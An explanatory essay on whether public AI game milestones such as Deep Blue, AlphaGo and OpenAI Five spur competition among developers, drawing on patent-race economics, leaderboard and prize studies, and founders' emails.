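# Do game-playing milestones drive competition in AI capabilities?

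## Game milestones in AI from chess to ARC-AGI-3

A game milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is the first public result at a named level in a game, such as a program's first win over a world champion. Researchers were working towards such results before the field had a name. Togelius (2016) recounts in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* that Alan Turing devised a way for a machine to play chess before a computer existed to run it, and did the calculations himself with pen and paper. Later milestones came in backgammon, chess, Go, poker and several video games, followed in 2026 by ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that give the player no instructions.

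Companies present these results as evidence about capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do rather than how safe or well controlled it is. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on the game, the rules and the opponent.

### Why researchers use games

The most practical reason for using games as milestones is that they have rules and an end, so nobody has to argue about whether the program won. *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, a paper on an IBM backgammon program, adds that a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the outcome.

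Togelius turned to games because they allowed much faster experiments than robots did. He had planned to build robots that learned from their mistakes, but found that a robot would have to attempt each task thousands of times, at a few minutes per attempt. A simple experiment took days, and the robot usually broke down before finishing. A computer can play millions of board-game moves in a second, and many video games can run at many times their normal speed.

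Games also have ranked human experts, so people who will never read a technical paper can understand a claim like "better than the world champion." Games have an audience, too. More than 200 million people watched AlphaGo, a Go program by Google's AI company DeepMind, play the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. Google reported at the time that sales of Go boards surged in Korea.

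### How a program learns by playing itself

Many of the best-known game programs learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. A simple example is TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s. After each roll of the dice, the program estimated the chance that each legal move would lead to a win. It did this with a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changed the connections slightly, so that a position would score higher next time if the game had ended in a win and lower if it had ended in a loss.

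TD-Gammon learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* reports that it played about 300,000 games in a month, roughly three times what most backgammon masters play in a lifetime. In 1992 the program won 19 games and lost 19 at a World Cup of Backgammon event. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains why self-play has an advantage over copying human experts: a program that learns from a fixed set of examples can only be as good as those examples, while in self-play the examples improve as the player does.

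Self-play consumes compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. TD-Gammon needed one workstation. OpenAI Five, a program that the AI company OpenAI built for the team video game Dota 2, played about 45,000 years' worth of games against itself in ten months, and OpenAI (2019) reports that the training used 800 petaflop/s-days of compute. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for one day. Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion in 1997, performed 11.38 billion calculations a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. At that speed, OpenAI Five's training would have taken about 190,000 years. OpenAI's researchers found that they mainly needed scale for Dota 2, rather than the sophisticated new algorithms they had expected to need.

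### Benchmarks, milestones and contests

*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) distinguishes between benchmarks, milestone challenges and competitions, terms that people often use interchangeably. It defines a benchmark as a set of test cases that pose different challenges, so that researchers can learn a method's strengths and weaknesses. A milestone challenge is one specific problem, in one environment and under stated constraints, that tests the limits of current methods. A competition is an event with criteria for winning, which inevitably favour some approaches over others.

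Loosely, a game benchmark is one or more games with a fixed scoring rule on which researchers compare AI systems. One benchmark can produce several milestones, as the games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, did. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one kind of network on seven of these games, using only the pixels and the score, and it beat a human expert on three. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, described results on 49 games. The last of these milestones came when Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented an agent that passed the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set.

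A weakness of contests is that entries can improve without showing much about intelligence in general. Togelius describes a car-racing contest whose early leaders trained neural networks to keep the car on the track. The driving improved in later years, when most of the best entries steered by hand-written rules and used learning only to pick up the shape of the track.

"Contest" is a safer word than "competition" for such an event, because "competition" can also mean developers changing their effort, spending or timing in response to what rivals do or may do. That second meaning matters more once companies and governments are watching. Either can happen without the other.

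### The main milestones

Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules that human experts had devised. IBM then looked for another contest between human and machine and chose the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where the difficulty was understanding the question. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* describes five years of work by a team of more than two dozen people.

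Deep Blue's method did not work for Go, which has too many possible positions and no good hand-written rule for telling who is ahead. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and that experts thought grandmaster play was at least ten years off. AlphaGo reached that level in 2016 with two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to predict the winner. In May 2017 it beat the world number one, Ke Jie, in all three games of their match (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is retiring after beating the world's best*). Hassabis and Silver (2017) then announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that it would play no more matches.

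Poker adds hidden cards, so a good bet depends on what the opponent probably holds. A player can only infer this from earlier bets, which depend in turn on what the opponent thinks the player holds. Programs from two university teams beat professionals within a few months of each other. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes one, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* describes the other, Libratus.

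Dota 2 and the strategy game StarCraft II also hide most of the map, and they run in real time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports about 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota 2, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a study of how fairly such matches compare people with machines, describes DeepMind's later programs, AlphaZero and AlphaStar.

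| Date | Game and system | Builder | Result | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess: Deep Blue | IBM | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 | Tournament time controls; Kasparov had no games by the new machine to study |
| 2011 | *Jeopardy!*: Watson | IBM | Won $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for two past champions | No internet connection; clues arrived as electronic text |
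| 2013–2015 | Atari: deep Q-network | DeepMind | Above a human expert on 3 of 7 games, as Mnih and colleagues reported; later above 75% of a professional's level on more than half of 49, by Kumaran and Hassabis's account | Trained on each game separately |
| 2016–2017 | Go: AlphaGo | Google DeepMind | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, then Ke Jie 3–0 | The version that beat Lee learned first from expert human games |
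| 2017 | Poker: Libratus | Carnegie Mellon University | Finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead of four professionals after 120,000 hands | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em only |
| 2017 | Poker: DeepStack | Moravčík and colleagues, in Alberta and Prague | Beat professionals in a study of 44,000 hands | The same two-player game; the program weighed only a few bet sizes |
| 2017–2018 | Go, chess and shogi: AlphaZero | DeepMind | Beat the top programs in all three, as Canaan and colleagues relate | No human opponents; separate training for each game |
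| 2017–2019 | Dota 2: one-on-one bot, then OpenAI Five | OpenAI | Beat former champion Dendi 2–0 in 2017 and the champion team OG 2–0 in 2019 | One-on-one in 2017; 17 of 117 heroes in 2019, with some items excluded |
| 2019 | StarCraft II: AlphaStar | DeepMind | Beat two professionals in private and lost a live match; later reached Grandmaster level, as Volz and Naujoks note | The version that won in private could view the whole map at once, except areas the game hides |
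| 2022 | Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation: Cicero | Meta | Placed in the top tenth of players in an online league, over 40 games | Fast games with five-minute rounds of talks; opponents did not know they faced a program |
| 2025 | Pokémon: Claude and Gemini | Anthropic; Google | Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in *Pokémon Red*; Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* | Extra software read the game's memory and helped with navigation |
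| 2025 | Chess: general language models | Several; Google's Kaggle ran the event | OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final | No human opponents and no help from chess programs |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation | A benchmark, with no champion to beat | No instructions; scoring compares a system's number of moves with people's |

The entries from 2025 on feature Claude, Gemini and o3, which are language models trained mostly on text and sold for general use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not build them to play games, and a dedicated chess program from the 1990s would easily beat the 2025 chess finalists. To play Pokémon, such a model needs a harness, which is software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A good harness can do a fair share of the playing, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

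### Why "beat the humans" is hard to judge

Saying that a program "beat" a human player could mislead as early as 1962, when a checkers program by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel won a game against Robert Nealey. IBM's research newsletter called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that Nealey did not win the state title until four years after that game, and that it was not a title that masters held.

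Kasparov, Lee Sedol and OG were all elite opponents, but it is less clear whether they and the machines competed on equal terms. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a match can be unequal: what each side perceives, how it acts, how much it has played, what compiled knowledge it can use, its computing power, its exposure to nerves and fatigue, and its common sense about the world. Common sense usually favours people, who can guess that coins are worth collecting and fire should be avoided, while most of the other differences favour the machine.

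The most visible complaint is about speed. Watson received each clue as text at the moment the human players saw it, and often buzzed in faster. OpenAI deliberately slowed its Dota program to respond to a surprise after 167 to 267 milliseconds. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who still saw OpenAI's bots interrupt spells and combine attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. Berner and colleagues' description of the system suggests an explanation that a delay doesn't address. Copies of a single network ran all five heroes on nearly identical information, and each copy took in everything visible at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it.

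After AlphaStar's private wins and before its live match, DeepMind tried to narrow this kind of gap by making the program move a camera around the map, as a human player does. AlphaStar lost the live match. One game with a changed program is weak evidence that the earlier, wider view of the map explained the private wins, but the loss does make those wins harder to interpret.

Restricted rules matter more, because they can decide the result. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought its items. In a blog post about the final, Irpan (2019) regretted that strategies learned with so few heroes might not carry over to the full game. OpenAI had trained for several weeks with up to 25 heroes, but play with the newer ones reached only about the 95th percentile of players, well short of professional level. In April 2019, OpenAI therefore showed mastery of a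 more restricted game than the one in which OG had won its title.

The third complaint concerns access to game data. The University of Alberta's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that before the 1997 rematch, outsiders knew only that the machine had new chips and that a grandmaster had been working on it full-time. Kasparov argued that he should have seen its earlier games. IBM's team had all of his and had prepared most thoroughly for the openings it expected him to play, although none of that preparation came up in the match. The Libratus match had a milder version of the same imbalance. The four professionals compared notes throughout the 20 days, while each night a supercomputer fixed the three worst weaknesses they had found.

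One remedy is to let many people play against the program, as OpenAI did for four days in April 2019. Its program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 per cent excluding the games that the human side abandoned, which made up nearly half of its wins. Even so, one team found a way to beat it ten times in a row. A single match against champions would probably not have revealed this, but most developers stopped after such a match. IBM retired Deep Blue after its win, and DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competitive play.

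Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would need a machine that is more or less a human being, and that no single game can establish human-level intelligence, but they do not dismiss the results. After a win, researchers often remove some of the aids their system relied on. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned without any human games and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It seems right to read each row of the table above as solid evidence about one system under the conditions in the last column, and as weaker evidence about anything broader.

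Rivals, investors and ministers did not necessarily take the last column into account, and their reaction to a win may not depend on whether it was fair. The effect of these milestones is therefore a separate question from their scientific worth. Did they increase competition between developers or between governments? If so, did they do it by proving that a method worked, by attracting money and recruits, or by hurting someone's pride? The effect would matter for safety if the milestones fed racing dynamics, in which each party speeds up and accepts more risk because it expects the others to.

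## The case that game milestones set off competition

The argument that game milestones set off competition rests on what rivals learn from a win, not on whether anyone cares about Go. A laboratory deciding whether to start a project, how much to spend and how fast to go has to guess how hard the problem is and how far other teams have got. A public win gives it some of this information. If that changes the laboratory's decision, the milestone has caused competition, even if the game has no commercial value and the match was unfair.

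### How a win could reach a rival's decisions

Game milestones could set off competition in four ways, the most direct of which is by changing what rivals believe is possible. AlphaGo overturned experts' forecasts about Go. Togelius's chapter on games describes Go programs as no match for good human players "up until recently", then mentions AlphaGo's defeat of the European champion, which was announced between two of his revisions. A result like that gives a researcher who had given up on a method a reason to try it again.

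Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modeled this reaction in a research race where firms do not know how hard the problem is. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm's chance of winning falls because the rival is now ahead. But the firm also thinks, in Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?", because it has learned that the problem may be easier than it feared.

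A win also shows who is ahead. Companies keep much of their progress private, so a team can believe it is level with a rival until it watches the rival beat a champion. The team might then work harder or decide it can't catch up.

Publicity also attracts recruits and funders, some of whom go to other teams. Soon after OpenAI's bot beat Dendi at Dota 2 in 2017, researchers at the UK's Digital Creativity Labs wrote in The Conversation that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies investing millions of dollars in AI that plays games at a superhuman level. They said the companies were interested because games offer an easy measure of performance that the public will follow.

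Finally, a win gives the next team a target that outsiders understand. A research manager would struggle to explain to a board why the company should pay for better reinforcement learning, but "beat the world champions at StarCraft" needs little explanation. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, wrote that "Benchmarks create competitions, and competitions are compelling." Woods meant this partly as a complaint, worrying that a field chasing higher scores might stop checking whether it was learning anything. Because Woods wanted less of this behaviour, the remark is fairly good evidence that it exists.

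If a win encourages rivals, developers have a reason to keep it quiet, yet they publicize their wins widely. Choi's model offers a possible explanation of why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because competitors who saw it would learn that the work is feasible. Developers who hold a televised match must expect the gain in reputation, staff and money to outweigh the disadvantage of helping rivals in this way. On this view, the competition is a side effect of the publicity, and developers need not intend to start a race.

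### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A lab is considering a project that uses a rival's method. It thinks the method has a 20% chance of working. If it does work, the lab has a 30% chance of beating everyone else to a prize worth 100. Entering costs 12. The lab's expected gain before costs is

chance the method works × chance of winning if it works × prize,

or 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6. That is less than 12, so the lab stays out.

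Then the rival reaches a milestone that was four times more likely if the method works than if it doesn't. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The milestone multiplies those odds by four, which makes them even, so the lab now gives the method a 50% chance of working. The lab's expected gain rises to 15, and it enters.

The same milestone may also reveal that the rival has a large lead. If this cuts the lab's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, the expected gain is only 10 and the lab stays out after all. In the last row of the table, the rival also publishes its method and the lab recovers half of the lost ground.

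| Situation | Chance the method works | Chance of winning if it works | Expected gain | Decision at a cost of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the milestone | 20% | 30% | 6 | Stay out |
| After the milestone | 50% | 30% | 15 | Enter |
| After a milestone that reveals a large lead | 50% | 20% | 10 | Stay out |
| The same, but the rival publishes its method | 50% | 25% | 12.5 | Enter, just |

Once the lab is 50% confident in the method, it enters whenever its chance of winning is above 24%. So a fairly small change in the apparent lead can reverse its decision.

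The effect of a milestone also depends on what the lab believed beforehand. Suppose another lab was already 90% sure of the method. Its expected gain was 27, so it was already in the race. The milestone raises its confidence only to about 97%, and if its chance of winning falls to 20%, its expected gain drops to about 19, which is still enough to keep it in the race. A milestone can therefore bring in labs that had doubts while giving convinced labs a reason to spend less, and the total effect depends on how many there are of each.

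### When a lead makes rivals give up

Economists study this trade-off in models of patent races, where several firms work on the same invention and the first to finish takes most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, begins with a case that strongly discourages followers. Two firms do research, and each firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience. The reward is large enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both.

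Suppose one firm starts slightly earlier. If both carry on, the early firm will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a competitor. The late firm would still expect a loss at that point, so it would have to quit. It can work this out in advance, so even a tiny head start is enough to make it quit at the beginning and save its money.

The late firm could still have won, because discovery involves luck, but it could never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues found two conditions under which a late firm can. One is that research comes in stages, so a follower can get lucky and finish a stage first. The other is that firms see each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader responds. Under these conditions firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the others drop out if one gets far enough ahead.

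Research on games seems closer to the version with leapfrogging. Teams work privately for months before announcing anything, and a winner that publishes its method gives away part of its lead. The field also keeps moving to new games. DeepMind ended the race to beat a Go champion, but its win did not give it the same lead in Dota 2, where another team could start with much of the same published knowledge.

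In most later models, races are most intense when they are close. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that in a two-stage race between two firms, the leader works harder than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower catches up. A milestone that brings a follower level with the leader would then spur more competition than one that puts the leader out of reach. But the results depend on the assumptions. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, let firms build up knowledge during the race and found that, under some conditions, the follower tries to catch up.

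*Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, considers two effects of a rival's progress. It can encourage competitors by suggesting that the goal is feasible (the encouragement effect) and discourage them by showing that they are behind (the competition effect). One example in the paper is the Netflix Prize, offered for improving the company's recommendation algorithm by 10%, with a first progress prize at 1%. If everyone already knows that 10% is achievable, then when one team reaches 1%, the others mainly learn that they are behind. If nobody knows, the same news can keep struggling teams working when they might otherwise conclude that the goal is impossible.

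Game milestones probably stimulate rivals most when researchers still doubt that the goal is achievable. AlphaGo's first wins came at such a time. Rivals would learn much less about what is possible from a second program that reached the same level at Go.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) used a patent-race model to study competition for commercial leadership among the companies that now lead AI. Gan found that each additional lab makes the others race harder, provided that the industry's total risk at a given research effort does not depend on the number of labs. A milestone that brought in one new competitor could therefore speed up the existing ones too. But each lab in the model chooses a single level of research for the whole period, so the model cannot show how labs would react to news partway through.

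### Evidence from leaderboards

Whether people respond to such news is easier to study in small contests than in AI laboratories. On Kaggle, which hosted the 2025 chess event for language models, teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset, and a public leaderboard shows every team's scores as they come in. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 Kaggle contests, which had an average of 894 teams and an average prize of about $30,000.

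All of these contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall built a model to simulate the same contests with the leaderboard hidden. In the model, which they fitted to the teams' real decisions, each team repeatedly weighs the effort of another submission against its chance of winning. They estimate that the leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average. Most of the extra submissions came from stronger teams. In about a fifth of the contests, though, the best score was lower with the leaderboard.

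They also ran an experiment that did not rely on the model. They divided 220 University of Illinois students into 44 ten-day contests of five people, with a $50 gift card for the most accurate predictions. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. Those without one received about 32 fewer submissions on average (roughly 8 instead of 39), and their best scores were lower by 30% of the average best score. This is strong evidence that seeing rivals' results can change how hard people work.

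The closest thing to a game milestone in the Kaggle data is a sudden jump in the top score. Just after such a jump, submissions fell by about 2% overall. Teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the rest submitted about 4% less. This matches the idea that a rival's success discourages weak competitors and spurs strong ones. But it is weaker evidence than the experiment, since some of those teams may have finished in the top ten because they kept submitting.

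Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, found a similar split with a design that avoids this problem. They studied 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests that assigned people at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. If AI developers behave the same way, a milestone would concentrate effort among a few leading laboratories and could intensify the race between them even while reducing the number of teams.

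Lemus and Marshall found that leaderboards increased effort more in contests where submissions were expensive relative to the prize, and in those where strong teams' scores varied widely, as they might when there are many ways to attack a problem. Both conditions seem to describe ambitious AI projects, which makes the comparison with AI more plausible. In most of the Kaggle contests, the teams' estimated total costs also exceeded the prize, so the teams collectively put in more than the prize money alone could repay.

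Still, a student competing for a gift card is in a very different position from a company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars. These studies also provide little evidence about whether rankings attract new competitors. Their participants had already signed up for a contest, and in the student experiment the leaderboard had no significant effect on how many of them took part. The results therefore give much stronger support to the claim that rankings make existing rivals work harder than to the claim that a milestone brings in new ones.

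### Evidence from prizes

Prizes offer better evidence on whether competitions attract entrants. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) examined the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 inventions, and the Society made 1,986 awards. It announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, often in the field.

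A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Society might have offered prizes in areas where inventors were already busy. Brunt and colleagues got around this by using a scheme the Society adopted in 1855, which for some years rotated the prizes between three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, regardless of what inventors were doing. In those years, the effects of monetary prizes and gold medals on both entries and patents were larger. If the prizes had only followed inventors' existing work, their apparent effect should have disappeared. They also found no sign that inventors were merely switching from one kind of machine to another, and patenting rose even among inventors who never entered.

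Prestige seems to have mattered more than money. On average, the cash prizes covered only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine. The gold medal had the largest effect on entries, though the exact size of that effect is uncertain because the Society announced only 16 of them. Winners also valued the publicity. This helps the case that game milestones set off competition, because beating a champion also brings prestige that may be worth far more than any prize money.

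The Society's records even include a response to a foreign rival's win. At the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851, it gave a gold medal to Cyrus McCormick, an American, for his reaping machine. British reapers were far behind, so the Society offered a series of prizes for better harvesting machinery. In 1876 its representative at an exhibition in Philadelphia reported that McCormick's machines could now bind the cut corn automatically. The Society offered a gold medal for a machine that could do this, and McCormick won it in 1878.

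In 1855 a group of established manufacturers complained that the prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition". A year later, another manufacturer objected that somebody would always be looking for a new improvement and "there is no knowing where will be the end to it".

The most relevant evidence for the claim about recruits comes from research on scientific prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, linked 405 prizes to the topics their winners were known for. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had gained 37% more new researchers than the matched topics and 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time.

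Jin and colleagues present the link between prizes and topic growth as an association, not proof of cause, because prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow. In a subset of topics with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, they found that differences in that funding did not explain the growth. The study therefore supports the idea that recognition attracts people more than the idea that it attracts money.

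However, *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors of commercially valuable items usually bypassed the prizes and took out patents. At first the Society refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent, whereas the agricultural society let them have both. By analogy, an AI company might compete over a game when the same research also helps its products, and ignore the game when it would take staff away from something more profitable.

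Within AI, Togelius claims most directly that contests stimulate work. He and his colleagues ran contests for programs that play *Super Mario Bros.*, *StarCraft*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and other games. In most of them, the winning program improved each time the contest was held. He writes that the contests "play an important role in catalyzing research in the community" and that many papers each year use the contest software to test new methods.

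Togelius organises these contests and calls his chapter "equal parts propaganda and science fiction", so this is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Many of the gains, as in his car-racing contest, came from engineering for one game, but teams can still compete hard over something of little scientific value. A bigger problem is that the number of papers about a game could rise because researchers changed subject, without anyone spending more or moving faster.

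### What this view predicts

If game milestones set off competition, rivals should change their budgets, hiring or timing soon after one and give it as a reason. Both kinds of evidence are needed. A budget that rises after a milestone might have been rising anyway, especially in a field growing as quickly as AI, and a manager who has long wanted more money will cite whatever win is in the news. The most convincing evidence would be a plan from before the milestone, a different plan from shortly afterwards, and a private document attributing the change to the milestone. Private messages such as Elon Musk's and Sam Altman's emails about OpenAI are more useful for this than public phrases such as "Sputnik moment", which the investor Kai-Fu Lee applied to AlphaGo's effect on China.

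The economics also suggests that the strongest responses should come from capable rivals who were nearly level with the winner or who had doubted that the method would work. Indifference among the winner's closest competitors would therefore count against the view, but the departure of teams far behind would not, since they may reasonably leave the race or choose another game.

How soon a milestone's effects would appear depends on the kind of change. A company can move a deadline or reassign staff within weeks. Among the farm inventors, patenting peaked in the year of the show, about a year after the Society announced the prizes. New researchers arrive more slowly. In Jin and colleagues' data, the extra growth began the year after a prize and was still widening a decade later. Over a decade, so much else changes in AI that it would be very hard to attribute such growth to one game.

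## The case that game milestones do not drive competition

Some researchers and executives doubt that wins at games make AI developers compete harder, for two reasons. The resource account is that developers compete because they have money, computing power, hard-to-hire staff and products to sell, and would do so even if nobody had built a Go program. The steering account is that games mainly affect what researchers study and which methods they use. Both could be true, since a company might base its budget on its revenue but choose its projects based on what is in the news.

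### Money, staff and products

OpenAI began with a worry about Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field, and wanted to pay them like start-up employees if the project worked.

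Altman sent this email eight months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional, so AlphaGo can't have been his reason. The email doesn't mention any games or explain why he thought Google might get there first. Earlier games may still have influenced him, since DeepMind had already published its Atari results and Google had bought the company in 2014.

The companies were also competing for staff before AlphaGo. On the day OpenAI launched, in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. When good researchers are scarce, companies have a reason to outbid each other whether or not one of them has just reached a game milestone.

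Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to run AI at Tesla, gave the fullest version of the resource account. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Musk that progress in AI was "primarily driven by systems—compute, data, infrastructure". He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that any company could quickly reimplement an improvement from a paper but could not quickly match another company's scale. Karpathy put DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 at about $250 million, not counting compute, and guessed that they might have reached $500 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016 and could easily afford this. OpenAI couldn't, and by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free.

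If Karpathy was right, a rival's win at a game should change few plans, because a lab that is behind needs more machines, not evidence that a method works. But he was not neutral, since he worked for Musk and his email went on to recommend attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". His point about copying also supports the opposite conclusion, because a rich company that can reimplement a method almost at once gains a lot from a public win that shows which method to copy. An hour before Karpathy's email, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk an email that said Dota and AlphaGo validated self-play and also called for a massive data centre.

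The field's history gives Karpathy some support. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a study of AI research up to 2021, describes AlexNet, a neural network that easily won a 2012 contest to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network. The main difference was that AlexNet ran on graphics cards, which allowed it to have 60 million adjustable connections, up from 10,000 in the earlier network. Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind a year later.

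Koch and Peterson report that by 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were together spending at least $20 billion a year on AI, more than three times what the US government spent on AI research. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles from which ARC-AGI-3 descends, told them that the cost of the largest training runs had risen from $1 million to $100 million, for models that were "maybe 2X better". These sums have grown much larger since.

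ImageNet is an awkward case for the resource account, though, because it was a public contest. The essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes companies "competing fiercely over the best dog breed classifiers". A public result may well have helped to start that wave of investment, but it had nothing to do with a game.

The obvious rival explanation for competition since 2022 is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released to the public in November of that year. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and a day later Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot in March. None of these companies was responding to a game. They all ran search engines, which earn money from people who type in questions, and ChatGPT could answer questions too.

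ChatGPT did everything a game milestone is supposed to do, showing rivals that a method worked and who was ahead, and giving managers an easily understood target. It also had customers, which AlphaGo never did. Google could have ignored a rival's win at Go and lost only some prestige, but ignoring ChatGPT would have put its main business at risk. It is therefore hard to say how much rivals were reacting to the demonstration and how much to the commercial stakes. ChatGPT also can't explain earlier events, including the founding of OpenAI and Microsoft's first investment in it in 2019.

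A more cynical version of the resource account treats public test results as advertising. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers choose to highlight are more "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a company in the market than standardised measurements. If so, a win at a game would only publicise an existing rivalry. That may be true of many announcements, but advertising can also intensify a rivalry if competitors feel they have to match it.

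### Racing fruit flies

The steering account predates these companies and began with chess. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was using to play chess. He called it the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap and reproduces quickly.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, liked the comparison but thought chess programmers had failed to live up to it. After Deep Blue's win, McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He had already complained in *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft from the time when a machine first beat a grandmaster, that chess programming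 had become more like a sport and a business.

McCarthy objected that programmers had discarded particular ideas. Early chess programs, like people, looked only at promising moves. They sometimes missed good ones, so around 1969 programmers switched to having the computer examine every move. An early Soviet program could skip a move that had already failed in a similar position. McCarthy wrote that later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.

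He also pointed out that people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each part more or less separately. Nobody had worked out how to make a program do this well. He thought people would play almost as well as usual on a board 8 squares by 32, while the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply.

McCarthy's remedy was to limit the computing power in tournaments, perhaps to one second a move on a single model of personal computer, so that programmers would have to win with better ideas. He didn't expect companies to mind the existing arrangement. He suspected they found it easier to justify chess as publicity than as research.

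### How one method took over computer chess

The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces why chess programming went this way to a key choice in 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. Shannon considered searching every line of play to a fixed depth and searching only the promising lines. He preferred the selective search but described in detail only the exhaustive one, which used a procedure called minimax.

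A minimax program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end, with higher numbers better for itself, and works backwards, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose a knight move allows two replies, which lead to scores of +5 and −2, while a pawn move allows two replies, which lead to +1 and +2. The knight move could lead to the highest score, but a competent opponent would choose the reply that leads to −2. The pawn move guarantees at least +1, so the program plays it.

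Shannon expected minimax programs to be slow and weak, but they were easy to write, and one fit in 1,024 bytes of memory. Programmers could change how a program scored positions without breaking the rest of it. Most importantly, minimax played better on faster computers, so its users could report progress each year without new ideas. Chess already had tournaments and numerical ratings that made this progress visible, while researchers working on language or reasoning had little to show. After a minimax program won the first computer chess championships of the Association for Computing Machinery in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned selective search.

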